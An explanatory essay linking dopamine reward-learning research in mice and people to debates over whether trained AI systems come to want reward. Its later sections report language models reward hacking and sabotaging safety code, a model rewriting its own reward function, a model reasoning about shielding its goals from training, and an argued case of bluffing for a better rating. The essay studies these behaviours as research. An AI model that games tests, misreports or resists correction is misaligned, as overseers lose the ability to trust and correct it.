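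Keramati and Gutkin proved that when reward is defined as a reduction in drive, an animal that maximises its discounted total reward also minimises its discounted total drive. The proof requires discounting. Without it, an animal whose drive climbs from 0 to 9 and later returns to 0 collects −9 + 9 = 0, the same total as an animal whose drive stays at 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a return five steps later, it collects −9 + 0.59 × 9 = −3.7, which is worse than staying at 0.

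An animal that learns this way should also act before a disturbance arrives. In one experiment, animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue each day. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. According to the theory, the animals had learned to raise their temperature in response to the cue because doing so prevented heat loss.

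Food takes time to reach the blood, so the brain cannot know at the first bite how much a meal will help. Keramati and Gutkin proposed that the brain uses taste as an estimate, and that a wrong estimate could lead to overeating. The dopamine system also receives a later correction. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found that 39 per cent of VTA dopamine neurons in thirsty mice became active about ten minutes after the mice started to drink, by which time the bottle was gone. Salty water, which dehydrates the body, excited dopamine neurons during drinking but did not produce the later rise. Mice learned to prefer whichever fluid rehydrated them, unless the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank.

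The same laboratory, led by Zachary Knight at the University of California, San Francisco, has found a pathway that does something similar for food (The Transmitter, *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food*, 2026). *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors* (Grove, Hakimi and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which mice licked two flavoured drinks, and licking one also sent sugar straight into the stomach. After six days, their preference for that flavour had risen from 35 to 81 per cent. It stayed near 50 per cent in mice whose VTA dopamine neurons the researchers silenced during training.

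Nutrients in the stomach raised dopamine in the front part of the basolateral amygdala after about 48 seconds, but not in the striatum. The rise was more than three times as large on the left side of the brain as on the right, and scans of people who drank a milkshake showed a similar left-sided response.

The team then replaced the nutrients with light, which activated dopamine axons in this part of the amygdala 20 seconds after mice licked a calorie-free flavoured drink. The mice came to prefer the flavour, but they would not work for the light alone, and the light did not make them eat more. Stimulating dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens encouraged eating and drinking but did not teach the mice to prefer a flavour.

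### One signal or one for each need

The model by Millidge and colleagues keeps a separate value and prediction error for each kind of reward. These values add up to the ordinary TD value when needs stay constant, so the two models differ only when needs change. They described two possible circuits. In one, each dopamine neuron serves a single kind of reward. In the other, each neuron carries its own mixture of errors, and the striatum can still learn the separate values.

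Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, tested mice that had learned to associate one tone with food and another with water. Among 84 dopamine neurons in hungry mice, 72 per cent responded to both tones, which counts against a circuit with neurons specialised for each reward. But hunger increased the response to the food tone, and thirst increased the response to the water tone. When the researchers activated hunger-promoting neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice, the average response to the food tone more than doubled, while the response to the water tone did not change.

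The brain must therefore adjust the signal for the body's needs before it reaches most dopamine neurons. The dopamine neurons that respond minutes after eating or drinking are more specialised, with largely separate groups for water and nutrients.

### Does reward create a desire for reward?

According to one argument, a learner trained on reward will come to want reward. Its premises are that reward selects the behaviour that earns it, that the learner forms a goal, and that this goal is the reward signal rather than the things that cause the signal.

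Dopamine stimulation experiments support the idea that reward selects behaviour, although animals also learn a great deal without reward. Outcome devaluation, the test that separates model-based from model-free control, also tests whether an animal is pursuing a goal. An animal that keeps working for a food it no longer wants is acting from habit, meaning that the situation triggers the behaviour whatever the consequences.

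Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Rewards became available every 30 seconds on average, and the mice trained on this schedule for either two or seven days. Before a test without rewards, the mice in each group filled up on either the flavour they had worked for or the other one. Mice with two days of training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, but mice with seven days did not.

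The researchers then reversed the rule, so that the drink came by itself every 20 seconds and each press restarted the clock. Reward had taught the overtrained mice to press, and they kept pressing more than the others, so they received fewer drinks. When the researchers silenced the outer dorsal striatum of overtrained mice, the mice again adjusted their pressing in both tests.

Habits are harder to induce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, whereas people who had trained for one day pressed less. Later attempts to replicate this failed, including those reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). Some researchers concluded that the task produces habits within a day, because many people in both training groups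 kept pressing.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that those people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead, and turned one of the two outcomes into a loss. Most of the 107 students they analysed stopped responding for that outcome, however long they had trained. Those who kept going had often misunderstood the instructions. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that the usual alternative test, in which responding prevents the reward, also failed to detect habits. Habits do appear when people have to respond very quickly, so people may have them but override them when they have time to think.

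A learner forms a goal in some conditions but not others, and the same animal can lose its goal with practice. Devaluation does not show whether the goal is the outcome itself or the dopamine signal it produces. A mouse that presses a lever less after filling up on vanilla must know that the lever brings vanilla, but it might want vanilla only for the dopamine and now expect less dopamine from it.

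Rats will work for direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons, which shows that the signal can become a goal, at least once an animal has experienced it. The amygdala pathway shows that a signal can drive learning without becoming a goal. An animal that pursued dopamine bursts for their own sake should lose interest in a perfectly reliable feeder, because a fully predicted pellet produces no burst.

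*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that rats trained to press for food when hungry keep pressing when full until they have eaten the food while full, just as the thirsty rats first had to drink sugar water while thirsty. Eating seems to teach the rat how much to want the food, and the food remains its goal.

### The dispute over artificial learners

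In 2021 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats, for example, has to learn to see, remember and plan. In a partial reply the same year, David Abel and colleagues proved that a reward that depends only on the current situation can't express some tasks, such as "keep going in the same direction, whichever it is". Silver's hypothesis concerns what training can produce, and leaves open what the trained agent wants.

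Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning will usually not want the reward signal itself. An agent that wanted it would rather get the signal without doing the task than do the task without getting the signal. Turner thinks this preference is unlikely because the signal strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a signal for putting rubbish in a bin, it was probably responding to rubbish and bins, so those responses grow stronger. A desire for the signal would grow only if the robot had already acted on thoughts about the signal.

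Training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot's target is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Turner's essay that a learner that understands its situation will earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. Suppose a program can answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, earning 1 for each. On the rest it can admit ignorance and earn nothing, or bluff and earn 0.5 on average. A program that aims at the truth averages 0.90, and one that aims at the rating averages 0.95. Training will keep pushing towards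 the second for as long as bluffing earns more than admitting ignorance. Turner's example of the red object does not cover this case, because here doing the task and maximising reward require different behaviour during training.

Steven Byrnes, who bases his view on the brain, thinks that what a learner comes to want depends on its early experiences. If the task and the reward coincide at first, it could come to want the task, the reward or both. If the two later diverge, a capable agent that wants the task may avoid experiences that would change what it wants, as many people avoid addictive drugs. In his account, people learn during their lifetimes from a complicated innate reward that covers things such as hunger, sex and friendship, while also building a world model by prediction. Christiano doubts that this explains human desires well. He says that the fear of death and the wish for one's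 children to succeed, for example, seem to need more than reinforcement learning.

Whether a learner aims at reward also depends on its algorithm. Turner later specified that his essay concerns model-free methods that adjust a policy directly. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's reply that reward is the target of a broad range of algorithms. A program that simulates several plans and picks the one with the most predicted reward aims at reward because its designer built it to. Brains also plan, so Turner's argument does not automatically apply to animals.

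### Evidence from language models

Language models often learn reward hacking, which means earning the signal in a way the designers did not intend, such as making a program pass its tests without doing its job. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

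The spread mostly disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although it still cheated. The signal was the same in both cases, but what the model learned depended on how it understood its own behaviour. This fits Turner's view better than the idea that training makes a model want the signal.

Cheating on a test is also different from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model on tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in only about 8 of 33,000 trials, but the researchers had never trained it to do this.

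Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value and prediction error inside language models. They trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The network needed fewer than 1 per cent of the model's units, which they called value neurons. Setting the top 1 per cent of these to zero in a single layer cut one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75 per cent to an average of 20 per cent, while doing the same to as many random units hardly changed it. In a test on one layer, zeroing value neurons barely changed the model's recall of facts.

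Other units followed changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. The researchers measured this chance by having the model finish its answer many times from each point. These "dopamine neurons" peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary, partly because the units they removed may simply have unusually large activity.

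The units resemble dopamine only in the form of their signal. Dopamine changes synapses, but the experiment does not show that these units change the model. A system can also predict success without wanting reward, just as a chess player can judge a position without caring who wins.

Some models reason about how the reward signal will change them. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without prompting, how its actions in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This reasoning treats the reward signal as a means of protecting a goal, and it resembles Turner's prediction that an agent will resist changes to its aims. However, a model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence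 of what drives its behaviour.

### Where the comparison with the brain fails

A rat keeps learning all its life, so it can stumble on a lever that activates its dopamine neurons and come to want the lever. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before they release it, so no reward signal changes the model during use, and its goals must have formed in training.

Language-model training also tends to reduce each answer to a single number that affects the whole model. The brain has several teaching signals that reach different places, including the threat signals in the tail of the striatum and the nutrient signal in the amygdala, so a fault in one can leave other kinds of learning intact. Silencing VTA dopamine neurons stopped Knight's mice from learning which flavour brought sugar, but they still learned to avoid a flavour that made them ill.

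The body also checks its own rewards, though imperfectly, as addictive drugs show. In other mice from Knight's laboratory, neurons in the amygdala responded less and less to an artificial sweetener during a single session but kept responding steadily to sugar. A language model has no second check unless its developers build one, so a wrong answer that the grader accepts changes the model just as a right one would.

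A rat receives rewards long before it could have any concept of a reward signal, and most people never learn that they have one. A language model, however, has read about reward signals, and about machines that pursue them, before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that this weakens one of his arguments, because training can strengthen thoughts about reward if the model already has them.
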